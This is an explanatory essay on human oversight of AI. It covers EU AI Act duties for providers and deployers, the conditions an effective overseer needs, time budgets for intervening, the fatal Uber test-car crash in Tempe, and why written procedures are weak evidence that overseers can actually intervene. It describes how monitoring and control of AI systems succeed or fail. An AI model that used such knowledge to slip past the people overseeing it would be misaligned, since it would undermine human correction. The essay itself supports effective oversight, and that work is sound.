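# Testing Human Oversight of AI: Why Written Standards Are Not Enough

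## Human oversight of AI and the duty to provide it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) exists when an organisation assigns particular people to monitor an AI system or its outputs and intervene to reduce the harm the system may do. These people, called overseers, have the power to intervene. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan before signing the report is an overseer, and so is a hospital safety officer who tracks the tool's errors from month to month.

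Organisations assign overseers because technical safeguards do not remove all risk. A model can become less accurate over time, fail in unusual cases or during a power cut, be manipulated by attackers, or treat one group of people worse than another. Several countries have therefore required human involvement by law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as already enforcing such requirements, though theirs are less specific than those in the European Union's AI Act.

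*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar on the subject. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong result has done something useful, but it is not oversight in this sense because nobody gave the nurse that job. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough by itself.

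Some organisations expect more of overseers than others. The least demanding arrangement is a handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the system carries on as usual and the overseer has to notice that a particular output is wrong. The hardest is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people reject bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

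### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues describe a patient who arrives at an emergency department with a suspected brain bleed. An AI tool analyses the head scan, highlights suspect regions, gives the probability of a haemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the queue. A radiologist then reads the scan and writes the diagnosis. They use this case to distinguish three layers of oversight.

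The radiologist on duty works in the *real-time layer*, judging individual outputs before they can do harm. If the tool has missed a bleed, the radiologist overrides it, corrects the report and alerts the surgeons.

In the *systemic layer*, senior radiologists, safety teams and the system's designers review many cases over weeks or months. They watch for changes in the rate of alerts, clusters of overrides, or a shift in performance after a software update. They can also intervene more broadly, by having the model retrained, limiting its use to certain patient groups or suspending it.

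Compliance officers and regulators make up the *compliance layer*. They check audit findings, incident notices and patients' complaints against the requirements of the law, the contract and the tool's certification. They can order retraining or take the tool out of use.

A hospital needs more than the first of these layers. Suppose the tool misses slightly more bleeds in elderly patients than in younger ones. A radiologist reading one scan at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, but a monthly table could show it, though too late to help a patient scanned tonight. People in each layer therefore have to pass warnings to the others. One person may also have a role in more than one layer. The radiologist, for example, uses the tool, oversees it, and reports odd patterns to the people who can change it.

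### Monitoring, intervening and two kinds of mistake

Oversight follows the same loop in every layer. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, act on that decision, and watch what happens next. The loop can break at several points. The overseer may lack the relevant information, fail to notice it on the screen, or misread it. Even an overseer who has understood everything may lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or may have no workable intervention in the time available.

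Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception for picking out a meaningful signal from noise. This approach gives two measures. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty outputs an overseer catches. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs the overseer wrongly rejects.

An invented example shows why both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are necessary. Suppose the AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 of them wrong. A radiologist who catches 40 of the 50 errors has a detection rate of 80%. If the same radiologist also rejects 19 of the 950 correct readings, the false-alarm rate is 2%. Someone who approves every reading gets the right answer on 95% of the scans but has a detection rate of zero. Rejecting every reading would catch all 50 errors but make the tool useless. Needless rejections can also cause harm,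 since overruling a correct reading may send a patient for unnecessary treatment.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, and it tends to lower the detection rate. When the tool raises no flag, a busy radiologist may feel reassured, look less closely, and miss a bleed that the tool also missed. Psychologists have studied automation bias in experiments for decades, and it is well known enough that European legislators named it in the law.

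### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, or if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, covered by the European product-safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as having no effect on classification, so a system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

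The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26* page). A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use (the Act, quoted by VDE, the German electrical engineering association). In the scan example, the company that sells the haemorrhage detector is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

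Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in such a way that the overseers are in a position to do five things:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
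2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so it sets no minimum score for any of them. On automation bias it requires only awareness, and a tired radiologist who knows about the bias can still fail to catch a bleed that the AI missed.

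A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. For the haemorrhage detector, this means that the flags stop and radiologists read the scans without them, provided that somebody has told them the tool is off. Air traffic control, another case in Gaube and colleagues' framework, is harder because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Controllers who switch off a faulty tool for predicting flight paths have to work out those paths themselves, immediately and with the same amount of traffic, so a safe state there depends on controllers who can still do the work without the tool.

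Article 14 lets the provider meet its duty by building oversight measures into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. It also bars deployers from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

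Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer is largely free to decide how to organise its staff to do this. Other paragraphs add duties that give the overseers' work some practical effect. The deployer must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the distributor and the authorities.

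Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. *Logging* is the automatic recording of what a system did and when. In a hospital, logs of the tool's outputs and the clinicians' responses would let the safety team replay a case or count how often clinicians overrode the tool. But if an entry records only that the radiologist accepted a result, the team cannot tell whether the radiologist looked at the scan first.

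Articles 14 and 26 place duties on organisations but none directly on the overseer, even though oversight depends on that person's attention and judgement. Article 14 covers the abilities the overseer must be given, and Article 26 covers assigning them the job.

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, are responsible for most enforcement, and deployers must cooperate with them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, expands the role of the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. Its powers include requesting information, inspecting sites and imposing fines. A hospital outside that group remains under its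 national authority even when the AI Office supervises the company that sold it the AI tool.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

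| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A haemorrhage detector that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device would fall under the later date. The legislators said they introduced the delay because member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and because the technical standards that would help companies comply, including a draft on human oversight, were not ready.

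The European Union did not change the wording of the two articles, but other amendments affect their scope. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can now limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where that applies. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a tool that first goes on sale in early 2027 and never changes much could stay outside both articles permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

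The same package also softened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

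### From duty to evidence

Much of what these articles require can be documented. A hospital can produce the name of the responsible radiologist, a training certificate, the provider's instructions and a diagram showing the stop button. Some organisations document far less. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, finds that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart when asked about Article 26(2) and assume that it is enough.

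Langer and colleagues describe two ways an auditor could test human oversight. The first is a checklist, which covers things like whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a button for intervening. The second is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period and see whether they detect the faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that need overriding. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it without its overseers ever catching an error. Watching people work costs far more, takes expertise that small firms seldom have, and may yield results that hold only for the setting of the study. If these problems aren't solved, the outcome may be what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, where overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The open question is what evidence would show that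 the people named in the documents can do what the documents require of them.

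## Written oversight and operational oversight

An organisation's *written oversight* consists of the roles, procedures, training records and controls that appear in its documents. Its *operational oversight* is what the assigned people detect, decide and do when the AI system goes wrong. For the hospital with the haemorrhage detector, written oversight is the documents it can produce, and operational oversight is what the radiologist does at three in the morning when the tool misses a bleed.

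An auditor can inspect the documents at any time, but operational oversight exists only while people are working. The most important part of it happens only when something fails, which is rare in a good system. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between the oversight *architecture*, a static description of the people, tools and rules, and the oversight *process*, the flow of information and action between them. Their distinction differs slightly from the one between written and operational oversight, because an organisation can also have a process that exists only on paper.

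### Oversight capacity

The claim "our radiologists can catch the tool's errors" is too vague to check. It leaves out which radiologists, which errors, how many scans they read and how fast they must respond. *Oversight capacity* is how reliably given overseers make the right intervention in time, for a stated fault under stated conditions. A complete claim about capacity has this form: these people, facing this fault, at this workload, make the right intervention within this time, this often. As a probability:

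capacity = P(right intervention within time T | overseers, fault, conditions)

The vertical bar means "given". In an invented example, the two radiologists on the night shift, reading 60 scans each, correct 90% of the tool's missed bleeds within 20 minutes. That figure may fall if they read 100 scans each, and it isn't evidence that they would notice a different fault, such as the tool attaching its results to the wrong patient's file.

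Capacity requires more than a high detection rate. A radiologist might catch 80% of the tool's errors, choose the right response to 90% of the errors caught, and complete that response in time in 75% of those cases. The capacity is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%, so almost half of the errors are not corrected in time.

One good night is operational oversight, but it does not establish capacity, since a tired radiologist may catch a particular bleed by luck.

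### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that a person must meet for that probability to be high. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they base the conditions on what a person needs in order to do that reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace that ignores them by default. Unattractive options still count, so an overseer with a button that halts an entire production line has causal power even if they are reluctant to press it.

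*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to make a decision that reduces the risk, even if that knowledge has gaps. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through on it. Severe lack of sleep can take it away. So can the job itself, if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer can act quickly and still have self-control in this sense, since Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as self-controlled.

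An overseer has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and other people. A manager who must both recruit the best candidates and correct the hiring tool's unfairness may have conflicting intentions. An overseer with bad intentions can increase the risks. For example, a racist supervising a university admissions system might override its high rankings of applicants of colour.

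Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met. They also argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer with no real power to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for it, whatever the job description says. People seem to notice when they lack such power. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

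Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They take it to mean knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it makes the conditions easier to meet but is not itself a condition.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its advice. If "sufficient" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, nobody can fully confirm that an overseer has it without seeing how well the overseer reduces the risk. The four conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting that it will work.

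Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions, linking epistemic access to monitoring and causal power to intervention, the two parts of the overseer's job. Intervention has two preconditions. *Oversight capability* covers the overseers' authority, skill and willingness, their grasp of the situation, and their coordination with one another. *Intervention feasibility* covers whether the action is available, whether it fits the case, and what effort, cost and new risk it brings. A clinical lead may have full authority to suspend the haemorrhage detector. But if only one radiologist is on duty and the department relies on the tool to put urgent scans first, suspending it could delay treatment for a patient who is bleeding.

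Employers can influence most of this through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely but cannot rule out bad ones.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Organisations often take these conditions for granted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, lists twelve such assumptions in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025*, with an example for each. The briefing covers automated decision-making in general, including systems that do not use AI.

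| Subject | Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| Technology | The system will hand over to a person in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
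| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say but frequently followed an algorithm's reoffending scores |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | The advisory group for the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
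| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Interaction | Operators have suitable means of overriding the system | Polish employment advisers could override a profiling algorithm but had too much work and too little guidance |
| Interaction | Transparency and explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of treatment |
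| Interaction | Oversight can make up for the system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | The operator of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
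| Behaviour | Operators have fitting intentions | Australian officials processed automated debt notices without proper review because management put volume first |

Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. The studies of radiologists and clinicians compared people's decisions under different conditions, so they isolate the effect of bad advice fairly well. The exam-grading case is about an outside group that never had the power to intervene, so it reveals little about how operators behave when they have that power. Because the EDPS chose cases in which the assumptions failed, the examples show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often.

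Overseers lack time in several of these cases. Sterz and colleagues explain that an overseer with a few seconds to answer a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and that if the option to override lasts only a fraction of a second, the overseer also has no causal power.

### The time budget

An intervention helps only if it takes effect before the harm does. The time available has to cover four stages:

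time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time budget starts when a sign of the fault first becomes available to the overseer. The time for acting includes the system's response time. A car, for example, keeps moving after the driver presses the brake. Any delay in showing the sign leaves the overseer less time to respond.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people cannot oversee some systems in real time. A car's automatic fuel injection control, for example, is too fast for a person to follow. A programmer may have time to read the changes a language model makes to complex software, but even the people developing the software often do not understand what those changes will do. Diagnosis takes up the available time, so a faster stop button would not help.

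People have longer to intervene if they can undo the harm. A bank may still be able to reverse a fraudulent payment after it has gone through, so the deadline is the last moment when reversal is possible. When a car is about to hit someone, people have to intervene before the collision because the injury can't be reversed.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

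The company's written procedures clearly required operators to monitor the road and the driving system, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. Operators also had to report unusual events on a tablet. The company banned phone use while driving and could dismiss anyone who broke the ban. Its training lasted at least three weeks and included a written test, a driving test and practice on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The operator in Tempe had completed the training, had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received an award for good performance a few months earlier.

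The unit also had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as well, despite lacking experience in safety management. But the written guidance on what the person in the driver's seat should do was good.

The car's data and cameras allowed investigators to reconstruct what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
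| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian, but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| About 2 | The last moment, on the NTSB's estimate, for full braking to stop the car before it reaches her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
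| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber included the one-second pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

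An operator who waited for the alert therefore had 0.2 seconds to detect, diagnose, decide and act. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system first recognised the emergency, would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. The arrangement could work only if the operator spotted the danger without an alert.

An attentive operator could have done so. The streetlights were adequate, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB calculated that they would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The late alert alone therefore does not explain the death. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had been streaming a television show, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look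 away lasted 26.5 seconds.

Of the four conditions, the operator had causal power, since touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control immediately, and she had the chance to see what she needed to see. The failure could have been in either self-control or fitting intentions, and there is a reasonable case for each. Starting a television show at work looks like a failure of intention. But the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Sterz and colleagues allow either interpretation of such carelessness. The interpretation affects the remedy, because an employer can dismiss a badly motivated operator but has to redesign a job that would make most people inattentive.

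The NTSB's account of the company supports redesign. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber already knew that its phone ban did not always work, because it had identified 18 operators who broke it between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alarm when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

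### Approval, records, certificates and control

Human approval is one of several things an organisation may mistake for operational oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's only job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, which they say gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". The EDPS calls such decisions "quasi-automation", a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner. Approval becomes oversight when the person examines the case and could realistically reach a different conclusion.

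A record of the approval is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody clicked a button. In Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme in the EDPS's list, officials were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Agreement rates are also ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. One would expect that rate both from careful officers with a good tool and from officers who seldom question it.

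A training certificate is useful evidence that someone passed a particular test on a particular day, and Sterz and colleagues expect training to help with all four conditions. But a trainee who knows that a dummy is about to step into the road faces an easier task than an operator on the seventy-fourth trip round the same route. The Tempe operator had the skill the company had tested but was not using it.

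The last distinction is between oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood use *control* for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. They use *oversight* for policy and governance, and for finding and remedying failures, usually afterwards. By these definitions, much of a safety driver's work would count as control. Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly, to include a person stepping in before harm occurs.

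A mechanism that prevents harm is different from a person who prevents it. The Tempe car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving because it could interfere with the test system. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, assuming that the sensors worked ideally and the driver did not respond. In the simulations, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber could have made the car much safer by leaving the braking on, but that would not have made Uber's operators any better at watching the road.

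### Three borderline cases

An AI system may have a stop button that nobody has ever pressed. If the button works and the overseer knows when and how to use it, the overseer already has causal power, because a power exists whether or not anyone uses it. If a wire is loose, the button is a pseudo-option. The two cases look the same in the documents and in daily work until someone needs to stop the system, so the organisation may be able to stop it but has no good grounds for saying so.

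A reviewer can also have the authority to override a system but too little time to check its output. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the right to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to review 120 files, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The reviewer can check 48 files, or 40% of them. If the faulty files are spread evenly and the reviewer approves the rest unread, the detection rate cannot exceed 40%, even if every check is perfect. With only 48 files a day, the same person might catch nearly everything, so the low rate would not show that the reviewer is incapable. It would show that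 a reviewer can have authority without the capacity to use it effectively.

In the opposite case, a hospital has a good overseer but no written procedure. For example, the head of department might ask a senior radiologist to watch over the haemorrhage detector, and the radiologist might reliably catch its errors and get them corrected, without anyone writing any of this down. This is still operational oversight, since an assignment can be spoken, and the hospital may have considerable capacity.

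Such a hospital still has good reasons to document its oversight. When Gaube and colleagues documented oversight of a hiring system, they found that two people formally shared the job and that each might leave it to the other. Documents can expose that kind of problem before it causes harm. They also let other people learn the work. Without them, the hospital has nothing to give a replacement if the radiologist falls ill.

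## Why a written standard is not evidence of capacity

Suppose an inspector visits the hospital with the haemorrhage detector and finds its written oversight complete, with a named radiologist, a training certificate and a stop procedure. The case against relying on those documents has five premises:

1. Legislators require human oversight because they expect it to reduce harm.
2. Oversight reduces harm only if the overseers have the capacity to intervene when the need arises.
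3. Documents are weak evidence of capacity, because organisations without it can produce them too.
4. Ordinary operation seldom supplies the missing evidence.
5. Capacity can fade, and it can fail under pressure.

If all five hold, a standard that nobody has ever exercised does not justify relying on the overseers. The radiologists may still be excellent, but neither the hospital nor the inspector would have good grounds for thinking so.

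### What oversight is for

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which Langer and colleagues reprint, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The first premise is therefore part of the law for high-risk systems in Europe.

For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers often defend such rules by appealing to human dignity as well as safety. Someone refused a welfare payment may want a person to have considered the case, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm. Oversight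 could serve this purpose without reducing errors, but not if the official approves the refusal without reading the case.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since capacity means reliably making the right intervention in time. A legal duty does not create that capacity. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that making oversight mandatory leaves open whether it achieves its goals.

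A written standard can still help in one way, even if radiologists can't catch the tool's errors. A vendor that expects them to check its tool may build it more carefully. This benefit lasts only as long as the vendor believes in the checking, and it doesn't help a patient whose bleed the tool misses.

### What documents are worth as evidence

A finding supports a claim to the extent that it occurs more often when the claim is true than when it is false. In an example with invented figures, 200 hospitals use the haemorrhage detector. Oversight works in 100 of them but not in the other 100, and the inspector cannot tell which are which.

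| What the inspector finds | Hospitals where oversight works (of 100) | Hospitals where it does not (of 100) | Chance that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paperwork | 95 | 85 | 53% |
| Incomplete paperwork | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Overseers pass an exercise | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Overseers fail an exercise | 10 | 80 | 11% |

Before checking anything, the inspector has a 50% chance of being in a hospital where oversight works. Of the 180 hospitals with complete paperwork, oversight works in 95, or about 53%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from the paperwork. Of the 110 hospitals where overseers pass the exercise, oversight works in 90, or about 82%.

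The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(finding | oversight works) ÷ P(finding | oversight does not work)

The paperwork multiplies the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12, and the passed exercise multiplies them by 90/20, or 4.5. It would take 14 independent documents, each as informative as this one, to match one passed exercise. But a hospital's documents are far from independent, because the same compliance office tends to write them all.

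An inspector learns more from incomplete paperwork than from complete paperwork, because incomplete paperwork lowers the chance that the arrangement is good from 50% to 25%. Reading files is therefore a reasonable way to find bad arrangements, but it does little to confirm that an arrangement is good.

The result depends mostly on the invented assumption that 85% of non-working arrangements have good paperwork. If only 20% of these arrangements had good paperwork, the paperwork would be as informative as the exercise. Surgery allows an unusually direct comparison between records and practice. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with the patients' records. The hospital uses a 28-item version of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist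 to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the items on average, but the video showed that they completed 47%.

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked for allergies got no credit, and the real gap may be smaller. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, which might have made them more careful than usual. Silent checking also cannot explain the whole gap, because the video shows nine operations in which the team skipped the final phase of the checklist entirely, while the records show about three.

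Another study of gynaecological surgery, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, found the checklist form in 93% of patients' charts, but it was complete in only 22%. The study cites earlier work by van Klei and colleagues, who found 56% lower odds of death around the time of surgery when the team had completed the checklist, and no clear reduction when it was incomplete. Teams that finish checklists may be better teams, so the figures do not prove that the checklist saved lives, but they suggest that an auditor needs to check whether the form was completed as well as whether it is in the chart.

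Emergency planning in US nursing homes has a similar record. Homes must have written emergency plans and train their staff to prepare for emergencies, and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found that most met these requirements. For its report *Gaps Continue To Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response*, HHS OIG also visited 24 homes that had been through floods, hurricanes or wildfires between 2007 and 2010. These homes had struggled with unreliable transport contracts and poor coordination with local emergency managers, and their plans covered only about half the tasks on the government's own checklist. HHS OIG chose homes that had faced a disaster, so the visits cannot be used to estimate a national failure rate. In a later HHS OIG survey, *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies*,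 an estimated 77% of homes reported difficulties with preparedness, although most again met the federal requirements.

Part of the problem is how inspectors work. HHS OIG's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* criticises federal guidance for focusing more on which documents inspectors should collect than on how to judge their contents. A quarter of the state agencies said their inspectors typically had no expertise in emergency preparedness when hired.

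### Fantasy documents

An organisation can write a standard it lacks the capacity to meet without intending to deceive anyone. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as nuclear attack, reactor meltdown and huge oil spills. Clarke calls many of them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that have no real chance of working but serve as symbols of control and order.

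Clarke came to the idea in Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, as he recounts in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press). The oil industry had claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons within two months. In one set of figures, it assumed that 1,600 of every 4,000 barrels spilled would reach the shore and that crews would recover 1,500 of those. But by Clarke's account, no response to a spill on open water had recovered even 20% of the oil. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where recovery is possible, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill. Government agencies approved the plans without demanding realistic tests of the equipment.

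A hospital could make the same mistake in good faith. Its radiologists may be good at correcting one wrong reading during a quiet shift, and its managers may write a procedure that assumes the radiologists could also cope if the AI tool started mislabelling every scan.

In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) notes that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents are useless or harmful. Clarke sometimes treats them as having no effect on daily work, but elsewhere argues that they make organisations less vigilant, because people who believe in the plan take less care over prevention. Guillén suspects the second view is right but thinks the book needed more evidence for it. If that view is right, a written plan can reduce an organisation's capacity as well as fail to prove that it exists.

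Written standards are still necessary, because nobody can test overseers without first deciding what they are supposed to do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticises the government's 2023 biological security strategy because it set no deadlines by which anyone could measure progress. The inquiry argues that unless a government sets itself objective tests, neither the public nor the officials responsible can know whether it has failed. Langer and colleagues similarly argue that without concrete standards for AI oversight, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always explain afterwards why its own was the best available.

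The objection is sound, and a good standard should therefore set a measurable target, such as correcting 90% of missed bleeds within 20 minutes. An instruction like "Radiologists must remain vigilant" gives a tester nothing to measure. The choice of 90% is still a judgement, because, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But once the hospital has written the figure down, it can test whether its radiologists meet it.

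### Whether daily work is already a test

A hospital might reply that daily work tests its overseers more realistically than any exercise could, because they review a real system's outputs under real conditions.

The record of that work is harder to read than it looks. Suppose reviewers have approved 1,000 of the tool's outputs in a row without a single override. Suppose also that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and that the reviewers catch 80% of its errors. These are again invented figures. The reviewers should have met about 20 errors and overridden about 16:

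1,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 16

If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no overrides is (1 − 0.016)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about one in ten million. Something in the hospital's account must be wrong. The tool may make far fewer errors than the hospital thinks, the reviewers may catch far fewer than it thinks, or they may be correcting errors without logging them.

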